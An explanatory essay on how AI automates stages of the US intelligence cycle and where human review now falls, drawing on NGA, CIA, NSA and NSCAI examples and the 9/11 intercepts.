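# Automating the intelligence cycle with AI: how much machines may process before a person reviews it

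## The intelligence cycle and the point at which a person first looks

Intelligence agencies gather information that foreign governments and armed groups want to keep secret, and turn it into reports for policymakers and military commanders. *AI and Expertise*, a 2026 essay by a US counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes this work as a delegation of "senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, so she relies on an agency to intercept calls, photograph missile sites, or recruit someone who can attend.

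The *intelligence cycle* is the usual name for the steps between her question and the answer. Agencies divide it differently. The CIA's public briefing *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps, and the US intelligence community's guide *How The IC Works* lists six, the last being ongoing evaluation of the others. The most useful division for questions about automation is tasking, collection, processing, exploitation, analysis and dissemination. Software can now do some or all of the work at several of these stages. People disagree about how many stages an item may pass through before a person looks at it.

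### One phone call and one photograph

In a hypothetical case, the White House wants to know whether a country is moving missiles towards an ally's border. The evidence includes a phone call between two officers and a satellite image of a railway yard.

The cycle begins with *tasking*. Policymakers say what they need to know, and intelligence officials turn that into instructions, such as which telephone links or railway yard to monitor and on which days. Someone has to choose among targets because satellites and antennas are scarce. Bill Adkins, deputy head of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs US spy satellites, said in August that American capability is considerable but "not infinite" (NRO, 2026).

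*Collection* is the capture of information, as when a receiver records the call or a satellite photographs the yard. The result is raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined properly. The call may be a stream of encrypted digits, and the image may be a file of sensor readings.

*Processing* turns the collected material into something a person can use. Codebreakers and their computers decode the call, and a linguist transcribes and translates it. Technicians turn the sensor readings into a picture and fix its position on the map. Traditionally, the linguist is the first person to learn what the two officers said. She is also the first to judge whether a call is important, and she doesn't pass on one about a cousin's wedding.

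*Exploitation*, which the official six-step guide does not list separately, means extracting facts from the processed material. The linguist or a signals analyst notes from the transcript that a shipment reaches the yard on Thursday. An imagery analyst counts eleven long covered wagons in the picture. Robert Cardillo, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, told Federal News Network that under the old routine an image "had to have eyes, through a microscope, onto a table", and that somebody had to write down what they saw.

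In *analysis*, an all-source analyst, who may draw on every kind of reporting, considers the call and the image together with diplomatic cables and agents' reports, asks what else could explain the wagons, and writes a judgement. The result is *finished intelligence*, analysis written for a decision-maker. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an analyst in 2020 who does this with several queues of incoming reports, hand-kept spreadsheets and a "read, write, think" routine, and delivers something good enough and more or less on time.

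*Dissemination* delivers the product to its reader, for instance in the President's Daily Brief, and the reader's questions lead to new tasking. In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. An impatient official may ask for the translated call itself and receive it without any analysis.

On the ordinary route, though, several people have handled the call and the image by the time a sentence about missiles reaches the president. Each had a chance to notice a mistranslated word or a miscounted wagon. Automating a stage saves time for the person who did that work, but removes their chance to catch such errors.

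### What "human review" can mean

Officials who describe automation often add that people stay involved, but this assurance means little unless we know at what stage. The *review point* is the first stage at which a person examines a given item or product, and it can fall in five places.

1. **A person reads everything.** Nothing counts as intelligence until someone has looked at it. In Cardillo's day, he told Federal News Network, "either a human exploited it, or it didn't get exploited", and the image went into the library. So "everything" meant everything that the agency used, never everything that it collected.
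2. **A person reads only what software has flagged.** *Triage* is sorting items by likely importance, and the items that rank too low for anyone to read are the *unread remainder*. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA described a version of this in June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, an analyst there first runs computer vision (software that recognises objects in pictures), which helps him to know "which images to look at".
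3. **A person checks a draft.** Software has selected the material and written a text, and an analyst corrects it. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" belong here. They "won't do the thinking for our analysts", Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), but their tasks include drafting assessments, as The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds.
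4. **A person signs off a finished product.** A senior officer reads a complete report and approves it or sends it back. She sees the conclusions and perhaps the citations. Unless she goes looking for the intercepts, it is possible that no one has seen them.
5. **A person checks after release.** The product goes out, and any examination follows. In June 2025 NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that his agency was circulating products with the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which no human hand had touched. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes his reason for the label: commanders and the president can weigh the risk and "possibly ask additional questions".

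All five count as human review, so an agency could move from the first to the fourth and still truthfully say that a person reviews every report. One agency can also use several at once. NGA's label shows whether a machine did the exploitation or only the dissemination. Whitworth said in the same talk that a human may need to double-check the model for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

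The review point can also differ between a product and the individual items the software processed to produce it. An analyst who checks a draft may open the three intercepts it cites, but she will not open the four thousand that the software passed over, so those have no review point.

### How much there is to read

Volume is the main reason for moving the review point later. The best-known figure comes from a speech Cardillo gave on June 5, 2017, the text of which is NGA's *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017). He said that NGA would need eight million imagery analysts to exploit by hand the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. A single sensor in one combat theatre was already collecting the equivalent of three full seasons of National Football League games in high definition every day. He wanted to automate 75 percent of the analysts' tasks so that they could spend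 their time on the hardest quarter.

The eight million figure changed as people repeated it. Two months later, in NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data*, Cardillo dropped the word "commercial" and applied the number to all the imagery that NGA would receive. In NGA's *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), he remarked that even in good budget years the agency would be roughly 7.999 million short. Federal News Network gives six million. Cardillo did not show the arithmetic behind the estimate, which assumes that a person examines every picture. That was not the practice even when he worked with a microscope. The estimate gives a sense of how much imagery there is, but he did not estimate how much of it deserves a look.

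According to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, NGA stored more than 290 petabytes with one commercial cloud provider (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and delivered over 325 million unclassified images across the government in 2024. His successor, Bredenkamp (2026), projected in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, presented to a House subcommittee in April 2026, that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The NRO (2026) reported the same month that it had launched more than 200 satellites in a few years, and that its new constellation of smaller satellites made over 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day.

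A tripling in six years is steep, but far below the millionfold increase within five years that Cardillo thought possible in 2017. If the data had grown a millionfold to reach 290 petabytes, it would have started at about 290 gigabytes, which is less than the one sensor in his example produced in a day.

Analysts still face a very large volume of material after software has flagged objects in the images. Whitworth spoke of "millions of detects" a day, a detect being one object that software has picked out in an image. If there were only one million, and a person needed ten seconds to glance at each, reviewing a day's detections would take about 2,800 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of about 350 analysts. NGA therefore uses AI to sift the detections as well.

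Analysts also face time pressure. The NRO's new constellation has cut the time between collection and distribution from hours to single-digit minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. An analyst who wants to study a picture before anyone else acts on it has to finish within those minutes or delay distribution.

Overload is not new, however. Troy Meink, then the NRO's deputy head, said in remarks published by the NRO (2024) that the agency has had to cope with fast-growing volumes of data for nearly all of its six decades, but that its tools had changed.

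### From keyword lists to language models

Agencies that intercept communications have long used keyword filters, which compare each message with a list of names, numbers and words and pass on the matches. Such a filter misses a message about a missile if the two officers discussing it call it "the furniture". Machine learning, in which software infers a pattern from labelled examples, extended automatic sorting to pictures. According to Breaking Defense, US deputy secretary of defense Bob Work set up a task force in 2017 whose Project Maven was in operational use by early the next year. Drone video was an obvious candidate for automation. Cardillo said in his 2017 speech that analysts worked through it by hand, often duplicated one another's work and still left a great deal undiscovered. A year later he announced that NGA planned to apply automation to all of its imagery by the end of 2018,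 according to Trajectory Magazine's *Destination* (2018).

A strategy for all the agencies, *The AIM Initiative* ("augmenting intelligence using machines"), followed on January 16, 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). In it, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set a goal in the words of its second-in-command, Sue Gordon: "If it is knowable, and it is important, then we know it." The office acknowledged that a classifier trained on photographs taken on the ground may fail on photographs taken from above, that very small changes to an image may fool it, and that its training data matches the world less well over time. Early uses were modest. OODA Loop lists language processing at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and sorting imagery for human review at NGA.

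In these uses the software sorted, detected or translated, and a person still wrote the report. Large language models, which generate fluent text on request, can write the report itself. Analytic managers were wary at first, and *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, describes some who banned such tools or limited them to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. By April 2026 the CIA had produced its first intelligence report "written without human involvement", in the words of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). AI therefore drafted the report, but it is unclear from that phrase whether an officer read it before it was sent out, which is the difference between the fourth review point and the fifth.

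### Misses and false alarms

Any system that decides what people read will make two kinds of mistake. Suppose software screens 1,000 intercepted calls, of which 10 are important, and flags 50.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 8 | 2 |
| Unimportant | 42 | 948 |

The *base rate*, the share of all items that are important, is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The 2 important calls that the software failed to flag are *misses*, or false negatives. The 42 unimportant calls that it flagged are *false alarms*, or false positives. *Recall* is the share of important items that the software flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are important, here 8 of 50, or 16 percent.

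The linguists now listen to 50 calls instead of 1,000, though most of what they hear is still about weddings. If they ask the software to flag more, they will probably catch one of the two calls it missed and sit through many more false alarms. Precision is also easier to check than recall, because the linguists already listen to the 50 flagged calls. To measure recall, someone has to listen to the other 950, or to a fair sample of them.

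### Three views of how far to go

People who worry most about the calls that nobody has time to hear tend to want the most automation. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), urges agencies to automate every stage as far as possible and to run all available data through AI systems before any analyst reviews it. Others, including the CSIS task force, want machines to sort, summarise and test ideas while people keep the analysis itself, because software cannot replicate an analyst's contextual knowledge and critical thinking. A third group wants limits on what machines may read at all. They focus on the 1,000 calls rather than the 50, because in their view software that scans a private conversation has already searched it, whether or not a person ever listens.

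## What machines do at each stage today

The three camps disagree about systems that agencies have already begun to use. Nearly everything the public knows about those systems comes from officials' speeches and interviews. These are good evidence that a tool exists but weaker evidence that it works well, because outsiders can rarely test it and officials choose which successes to announce.

### Collection

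A satellite may capture more images than its radio link can send to the ground. Software on board can score each frame, for example by cloud cover or the presence of vehicles, and send the best frames first. If the memory fills up before the next pass over a ground station, the satellite overwrites the rest. Civilian satellites already drop cloudy pictures in this way. Nobody ever sees the discarded frames, whereas an image that an analyst skips stays in the library, where she can find it if it later turns out to matter.

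The NRO does not disclose how much selection its own satellites do. Its director, Chris Scolese, told an industry conference in May that the agency must use AI to protect its satellites, monitor adversaries and deliver intelligence on time (NRO, 2026). His statement could refer to software in orbit, on the ground or both.

A detection by one sensor can also redirect another, which satellite operators call tipping and cueing. Suppose an antenna picks up a burst of military radio traffic near the yard at noon. Software works out which imaging satellites will pass overhead, weighs the new request against their existing orders, and finds that one could photograph the yard at 12:40 if it skipped a harbour. If the satellite is redirected, the harbour picture is never taken, so it won't appear in any count of unread items.

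According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's analytics provide tip-offs and alerts to "systems, collectors and analysts". A tip-off to a system could redirect a camera without anyone being involved, though NGA does not claim to do this. Its stated goal for scheduling is a service that continuously presents options to collection managers, who then choose. A manager who approves an order to photograph a yard may know only that software flagged the radio traffic behind it.

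### Processing

Transcription software cuts a recorded call into short slices, estimates which words each slice contains, and writes down the most likely sequence. A translation model then produces an English sentence in much the same way. Both compute less likely alternatives and normally discard them. If the line was poor and two weekdays were almost equally probable, the English text still gives only one and doesn't show that the other was possible.

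Speaker identification software turns a voice into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to lists made from recordings of known people, and produces a similarity score. The agency decides how high the score must be before it treats two voices as the same person's. A colonel with a heavy cold may score too low, and his call is then labeled "unknown speaker".

The call can reach this stage without anyone having listened to it. A linguist used to be the first person to learn what the two officers said, but may now read only an English translation or never see the conversation at all.

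It is hard to establish how much the National Security Agency (NSA) uses AI to process intercepted communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that has requested the agency's records (ACLU 2024), writes only that the NSA and others "may use" AI on intercepted calls and texts. The ACLU's Florida branch says more firmly that the NSA uses AI daily, including to help process human language and to monitor its own analysts, but adds that the public knows little more. The NSA does not publish error rates for its language tools, and its officials seldom discuss speaker identification.

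The CIA has said more about its work. Ewbank (2024), who used to run the agency's digital innovation directorate, says it uses AI for triage, translation and transcription. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that the agency processes huge amounts of foreign-language material, including video.

Once calls have been transcribed, software can sort the text. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* reports that NSA researchers had begun exploring this for large collections of documents. In the usual method, analysts mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a model learns which features go with relevance, then scores and ranks everything else. Analysts read from the top of the list until they run out of time, and the remaining documents go unread.

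Triage can also be much more limited. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, described a tool that alerted analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that the alert could not describe what had happened, because that was classified, and could only prompt the analyst to come in and look. The analyst then read the material herself, and the software affected only when she did so.

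The NSA wants to do more with AI. In September 2026 its cybersecurity chief said that tasks which take days or weeks will be done "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency is also reorganising, and *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) relays a report that one of its new mission centres will concentrate on AI. According to an unnamed source, the changes are due to start in October and the new structure is due to reach full capacity in January 2027. *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState, repeats another outlet's report of a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary", which also rests on an unnamed source. It is unclear what analysts can ask the tool or which material it searches.

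Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with the law, as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* likewise reports that NSA staff give final approval on compliance. This promise covers only legal compliance. An officer can establish that a translated call is lawful to use without finding out whether the translation is right. She also has no output to check for a call that the model ranked at the bottom of the list.

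### Exploitation

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects it finds. It is a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects of interest. Given a new image, it proposes boxes and gives each one a label, such as "covered wagon", and a score between 0 and 1. When boxes overlap so much that they probably surround the same object, it removes the extras. It then compares each remaining score with a *threshold*, a number someone chose in advance. Boxes that score above the threshold become detections, and the analyst does not see the rest.

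The railway yard in the earlier example contained eleven covered wagons. Suppose the detector scores nine of them above 0.70, one in deep shade at 0.55, and one half hidden by a footbridge at 0.30. It also draws boxes around two objects that are not wagons, a long shed roof at 0.60 and a stack of containers at 0.45.

| Threshold | Wagons detected | Wagons missed | False alarms | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
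| 0.70 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The picture and the model are the same in every row. At 0.50 the software reports eleven wagons, but one of them is a shed. Eleven happens to be the right number, so an analyst who compared only the totals would not notice the mistake.

A score of 0.60 means a 60 percent chance only if the developers have checked the scores against known examples and adjusted them. The choice of threshold also depends partly on how the user weighs missed targets against extra work. A commander searching for missile launchers may prefer the bottom row and accept the extra work. Across a whole country's imagery, that setting could produce more false detections, such as sheds, than analysts can review. NGA's public description of its detectors leaves out the thresholds, who sets them, and whether the agency keeps the boxes that score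 below them.

The best-known system of this type is NGA Maven. NGA took over the imagery side of the Pentagon's Project Maven in January 2023 and uses it to find, identify and locate objects in still images and video. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) distinguishes it from Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir makes to combine many kinds of data on one screen for military planners. After NGA Maven finds a vehicle in an image, a planner may see it on the Palantir screen beside social media posts and reports on the readiness of friendly units.

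Whitworth gave most of the public figures in a speech in May 2025. NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and they reached it through more than 35 tools. The models' delay in producing detections had fallen by 80 percent in a year. In one recent exercise, a targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. A team of 20 at Fort Bragg, using both Mavens, had matched or beaten an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

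These claims come from the head of the agency that runs the system and are mostly about speed and reach. The number of users shows how widely the detections are shared, but not how many of them anyone has checked against the imagery. Whitworth did not explain what counted as performance for the Fort Bragg team, and results from an exercise may not carry over to a war in which the other side is hiding its vehicles. NGA also says Maven has improved its models until they "meet or exceed" human performance, but it gives no test or number.

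Whitworth added that army leaders want units to make a thousand decisions an hour, choosing or dismissing a target each time. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A person would still look before every strike, but would have little time to find an older image of the same spot or ask a colleague.

Much of exploitation is monitoring, which means checking the same airfield or port day after day for anything unusual. Susan Kalweit, as head of NGA's analysis directorate, told a conference that her analysts spent 47 percent of their time on monitoring and that she wanted to cut this to under 15 percent, MeriTalk reported. To reduce that time, NGA began ASPEN, a five-year modernisation of its production systems, in May 2023. Its software is meant to learn the normal pattern of activity at a known site, so that analysts can look for unknown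 behaviour in unknown places. No one would then have a reason to open an image that fits the normal pattern. This is sensible for most images of most airfields, but only if the software has learned what is normal there. In April 2024 Mark Munsell, NGA's innovation director, said the US government had modelled and labelled about 3 percent of the planet, according to Bajak.

Software also extracts facts from text. Whitworth said NGA's maritime safety office now categorises 1,100 automated messages a day about hazards and ports, with 35 percent fewer data-entry errors. This is one of the few figures in his speech about mistakes, and it is fairly easy to check because the office can compare entries with the original messages.

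Intelligence services outside the United States have disclosed less. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024, according to Semafor. Sir Richard Moore, who led it until 2025, told a summit in Washington that AI fundamentally shortens the time needed to pick up battlefield information and act on it. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account by the event's host, SCSP, includes no system or figure with the remark. Whitworth claims the same advantage for Maven, but outsiders have even less evidence for testing Moore's claim.

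### Analysis

Analysts use language models mainly to search and summarise documents. The software first splits the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst types a question, such as whether a country is moving missiles towards the border, the software turns the question into numbers in the same way. It then gives a language model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, perhaps 20 out of 40,000. The model writes an answer from them, ideally with a reference after each statement.

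This method, called retrieval, makes the answer easier to check because the analyst can open the 20 passages. The other 39,980 go unread, even though nobody decided to triage them. One of them may report that the railway has ordered an unusual quantity of tarpaulin, but it ranks low because it doesn't mention missiles. The summary then leaves out most of what the 20 passages contain.

OSIRIS, a tool from the CIA's open-source branch, is the clearest public case. It uses unclassified material that is publicly or commercially available to write annotated summaries, and it has a chatbot for further questions. Bajak reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. It drew on models from several companies, which Mulchandani would not name. He also said that analysts must be able to mark with "absolute certainty" where information comes from,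 which is presumably why the summaries are annotated.

Other software has often already processed the text that OSIRIS summarises. Ewbank describes the open-source material itself as the result of AI-powered workflows, and says subject experts guide the system. A provincial news broadcast might therefore be transcribed, translated and sorted by machine before a language model summarises it in two lines. An analyst who clicks on the reference may arrive at the English translation. To check whether the presenter said "brigade", the analyst would have to go back to the recording and understand the language.

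Mulchandani told Fortune that OSIRIS was the only large-scale use of a language model that the CIA had disclosed at that time, and he would not discuss the agency's classified networks. But two months later Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI innovation, said that analysts were using generative AI in classified settings to search, write, brainstorm and produce counter-arguments, according to Washington Technology's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* (2024). An analyst loses little from a bad counter-argument, because it only gives her something extra to consider, whereas a summary stands in for documents that she will probably not read.

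Officials have cited the results of a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, in which the contractor Rhombus Power used AI on mostly public data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Bajak reports that it found twice as many companies, and 400 percent more people, in illegal or suspicious business than human analysts had. It also wrote evidence summaries for possible criminal cases. The totals would also have been higher if the software had used a looser standard for suspicion. To rule that out, an outsider would need to know how many of the extra names held up under investigation.

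### The CIA's coworkers and its autonomous report

Deputy director Ellis set out the CIA's plan for AI coworkers on April 9, 2026. All of the agency's analytic platforms would have them within two years, according to Semafor. Besides drafting, they would edit for clarity, point out trends, and compare drafts with the analytic tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US rules on matters such as sourcing and uncertainty. The same product could write a paragraph and check it against those rules. If one model did both, it might misread a source the same way both times and miss the error.

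Ellis said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and that the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, describes this as a move from a human "in the loop", who approves each step, to one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. An officer on the loop would mostly see what the agents passed on to her. In June, CIA director Ratcliffe described nearer-term work, including an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise the agency's data and make it easier to find (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He also said that only people can decide which path to follow, which is compatible with a human either in or on the loop.

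Ellis also said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder, citing Politico, reported that the CIA was testing 300 projects in areas such as data processing and translation. A project under test may never reach an analyst, so the number is better evidence of the agency's interest in AI than of how much it depends on AI.

Accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated report, which Ellis announced in the same speech, differ on how much of the work AI did. Defense One reported that AI had generated the report. Politico, as relayed by The Decoder, described it as "fully autonomous", and Semafor's account is similar. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted", which could also describe a report that an analyst wrote after asking a chatbot for a first draft.

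The CIA has not released the report, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading it. The public accounts do not give its subject, its length, the model that wrote it or its source material. They also do not establish whether a person chose that material, whether an officer read the text before it went out, who received it, or whether anyone later compared it with the sources.

It is also unclear what kind of report it was, since "intelligence report" can mean either raw reporting or finished intelligence. Legal Tech Monitor calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs agents abroad, but no other account confirms this. The directorate's involvement would matter a great deal because its officers write up what sources tell them, which counts as raw reporting in the intelligence cycle. Turning an officer's meeting notes into the standard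 format is a useful but fairly narrow task for a program, whereas producing finished intelligence could mean weighing intercepts against images to judge whether a country is moving missiles.

### Dissemination

At the last stage, software can put a result into a standard layout, work out who should receive it, and send it. NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" is the main public example, and it is better documented than the CIA's report because every product has a label. A matrix on the label separates exploitation from dissemination, and the possible combinations have quite different implications for the reader.

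| Exploitation | Dissemination | Has a person looked before the reader does? |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine | Yes, an analyst has examined the image |
| Machine | Person | Someone released the product, perhaps without opening the image |
| Machine | Machine | No |

Whitworth's remark about human hands describes the bottom row. He suggested in the same talk that NGA was the first of the 18 agencies to label such products routinely. He did not say how many products belong in each row, or how often readers who saw the label asked a question. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release the template or the full text of its disclosures.

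The spokesperson added that software also writes the label, using information included with the product. This is probably more reliable than asking a busy analyst to tick a box. But if that information were wrong, for instance if it credited an analyst with a count she never made, the label would be wrong too, and the reader would have no reason to doubt it.

Many detections also leave NGA without becoming a product. Maven feeds its results into other military programs, where they may appear as marks on a map. Whitworth described another system, GAMBLER, that creates detections in the field from drone imagery and sends them to handheld devices, where everyone from a brigade commander to members of a platoon can see them. He mentioned no analyst between the model and the handheld device. He described the machine-generated label as going around a product, and it is unclear whether a mark on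 a soldier's screen has a similar label.

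## The case for running everything through machines first

NGA's labelled products and the CIA's autonomous report came after years of argument that agencies should automate far more of their work. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, made the fullest version of that argument. *The Final Report* devotes one of its 16 chapters to intelligence, in which the commission claimed that intelligence would gain more from rapid adoption of AI than any other national security mission.

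### What the commission proposed

NSCAI told the agencies to start immediately to automate each stage of the cycle "to the greatest extent possible" and run all available data through AI systems "before human analyst review". Under that rule, the linguist in the missile example would see a call only after software had translated, ranked and summarised it.

Products should also go out at machine speed, in formats that other agencies' software can read without human help. For the photograph of the railway yard, this might be a table of the coordinates, the time, the type of object and the number counted. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) would have required such a version of every intelligence product, alongside the one for people. The commission acknowledged that this meant an entirely different approach to creating and reviewing finished intelligence.

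Once each discipline, such as signals or imagery, had automated its own work, the agencies would join them into one continuous pipeline run by "continually learning analytic engines", or models that keep adjusting as data arrives. Software, rather than an analyst, would then combine the call with the photograph. The draft gives 2030 as the date for this. In the final version, agencies were also to seek full automation of many tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance*.

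Analysts would still set the conditions under which software flags an item, review what it ranks highest, and supply context. Agencies would also decide deliberately when a person or a machine should act alone. But in its draft, the commission expected the ratio of human-led to machine-led analysis to "tip more heavily toward machines" as analysts gained trust in the systems. It conceded that some current systems were narrow and brittle, and it called for testing in a separate chapter so that such trust is justified.

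Most items would move to the second review point, where a person reads only what software has flagged. A product that passes straight from one agency's software to another's might go unreviewed until someone reads a later report that draws on it. If a detector had counted a shed as a wagon, the error could by then have redirected a satellite and entered an all-source draft.

### Most of the data has no reader

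Supporters of machine-first processing argue that most intercepted calls would otherwise go unheard, because there are too few linguists to listen to them. In 2002 the NSA was intercepting more than two million communications an hour, according to Pincus and Priest's Washington Post report, *NSA Sent a Warning on Eve of 9/11*. If a person spent one minute on each, reviewing a single day's interceptions would take about 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The agency promptly translated only a fraction of the foreign-language material and never analysed much of what it collected.

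International telephone traffic grew from 38 billion minutes to more than 100 billion during the 1990s, while the NSA lost about a third of its staff. Its director, Michael Hayden (2002), told Congress in his *Statement for the Record* that the agency was processing a smaller portion of what should have been available to it and did not know what it was missing.

The best argument for the commission's proposal is that even mediocre software is an improvement for calls that nobody would otherwise hear. If it finds six of every ten important calls among them, the agency has gained those six. The argument is largely right about these calls.

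The proposal goes further than that because it covers all data, including material that people already review. Suppose a linguist listens to every call on one general's private line. She knows his voice and his jokes, and she may catch less if she switches to a list of calls ranked by software. An agency could instead use software only on the material nobody reviews and let her keep listening to every call. It would also have to find people to examine whatever the software flagged, taking them away from other work.

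More processing can't help with events that no sensor captured, either. SCSP has described US intelligence as having both too much information and too little, because the agencies struggle to process what they collect while much of the world lies outside the range of their sensors.

### Related items sit in separate systems

Reading more is of limited use if related information is held in different agencies' computers. In the draft, the commission suggested that the most urgent reason to adopt AI might be the chance to "connect the dots before the next attack". Software that does this extracts names, telephone numbers, places and dates from each document, identifies which refer to the same person or thing, and links the files that mention it. It can compare millions of files, whereas an analyst usually has to suspect a link before looking for it.

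The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the obvious example. The Senate and House intelligence committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002) found that critical information about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had gone unused for as long as 18 months. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The next month, the FBI's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents suspected of planning a hijacking, but apparently nobody at the FBI connected his case to the Phoenix warning.

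Linking software could well have brought the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui file together. But agencies also failed to act on information they already had. FBI headquarters had the memo and took little interest in it, and the CIA knew that al-Mihdhar held a US visa but did not put him on a watchlist. Some of the separation between files was also deliberate. Hayden told the committees that Congress and the courts had put up barriers between intelligence and law enforcement for "very legitimate reasons". Software can't link files it has no permission to open, and engineers don't decide who grants that permission.

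Linking names also produces coincidences. Ten thousand names make almost 50 million possible pairs, and some pairs will share a landlord or a first name by chance. In 2000 US agencies learned that a man named "Khaled" had been in touch with a Middle Eastern site they suspected of links to terrorism, but they didn't know where he was. His first name alone would have matched a great many innocent people, and the agencies established only after the September 11 attacks that the caller was al-Mihdhar, phoning from inside the United States.

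The commission's example of successful data fusion came from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when US Northern Command built models from dozens of data sets. The models helped identify hotspots and match supplies to demand. This shows that combining data can improve predictions, but not that it does so when an adversary is trying to mislead the model.

### Rivals will automate anyway

Ewbank writes that China has already integrated AI into its intelligence and cyber operations, and uses it to harvest personal data from Americans. NSCAI argued in its draft that people alone could not fend off AI-enabled cyberattacks or swarms of drones, and that delay would push all the risk onto the next generation. The commission wanted a senior council to weigh the technical risks of new software against the operational risks of falling behind. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University,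 likewise says the agencies risk failure if they cannot adopt AI.

Defence against a fast automated attack probably requires software, because people can't respond quickly enough. Competition is a weaker reason to automate judgements about Chinese politics, since China's use of AI doesn't show that its analysis has improved. Hoover concludes that AI's promise lies in augmenting American collectors and analysts rather than replacing them.

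A capable rival may also be a reason for caution. The commission itself warned that adversaries with AI could leave US agencies more vulnerable to deception. An opponent who knows that software processes everything first can focus on fooling it, for instance by placing plywood decoy launchers where a detector will count them as real.

### Some intelligence expires in minutes

A mobile missile launcher may drive away twenty minutes after a satellite has photographed it. If an analyst takes half an hour to confirm what it is, her report will be accurate but too late to act on. The commission expected AI to cut the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds, which is partly why it wanted sensors to sort their own data and software to pass on intelligence products without manual handling.

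Plenty of intelligence stays useful for longer. An estimate of whether a government will survive until spring loses little value in an hour. The need for speed can therefore justify skipping a check on the launcher but not on the estimate. Faster processing also achieves little if the work then waits for someone else. *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an article in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, argues that tradecraft, rather than technology, has become a primary constraint on performance.

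### The intercepts of September 10, 2001

On September 10, 2001, the day before the attacks, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic that it did not translate until September 12. In Pincus and Priest's account, one read "The match is about to begin" and the other "Tomorrow is zero hour". CBS News' *9/10 Message* gives the first as "the match begins tomorrow".

The queue worked as its designers intended, despite the delay. According to Pincus and Priest, the messages came from a location or telephone number in a class that the NSA aimed to translate within two days. The top class included bin Laden and his senior assistants. The queue ranked messages by source because nobody could judge their content until someone had translated them. Hayden also asked the committees to consider whether the order of work had changed at 8:46 a.m. on September 11, when the first aircraft struck. If it had,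 the messages might have waited longer on an ordinary day.

Machine translation would remove that obstacle. Today's software could produce rough English within minutes, and a program that scored the text might put "tomorrow is zero hour" near the top of a linguist's list. She could check the Arabic the same evening, and the NSA could then have sent a report hours before the attacks instead of the day after.

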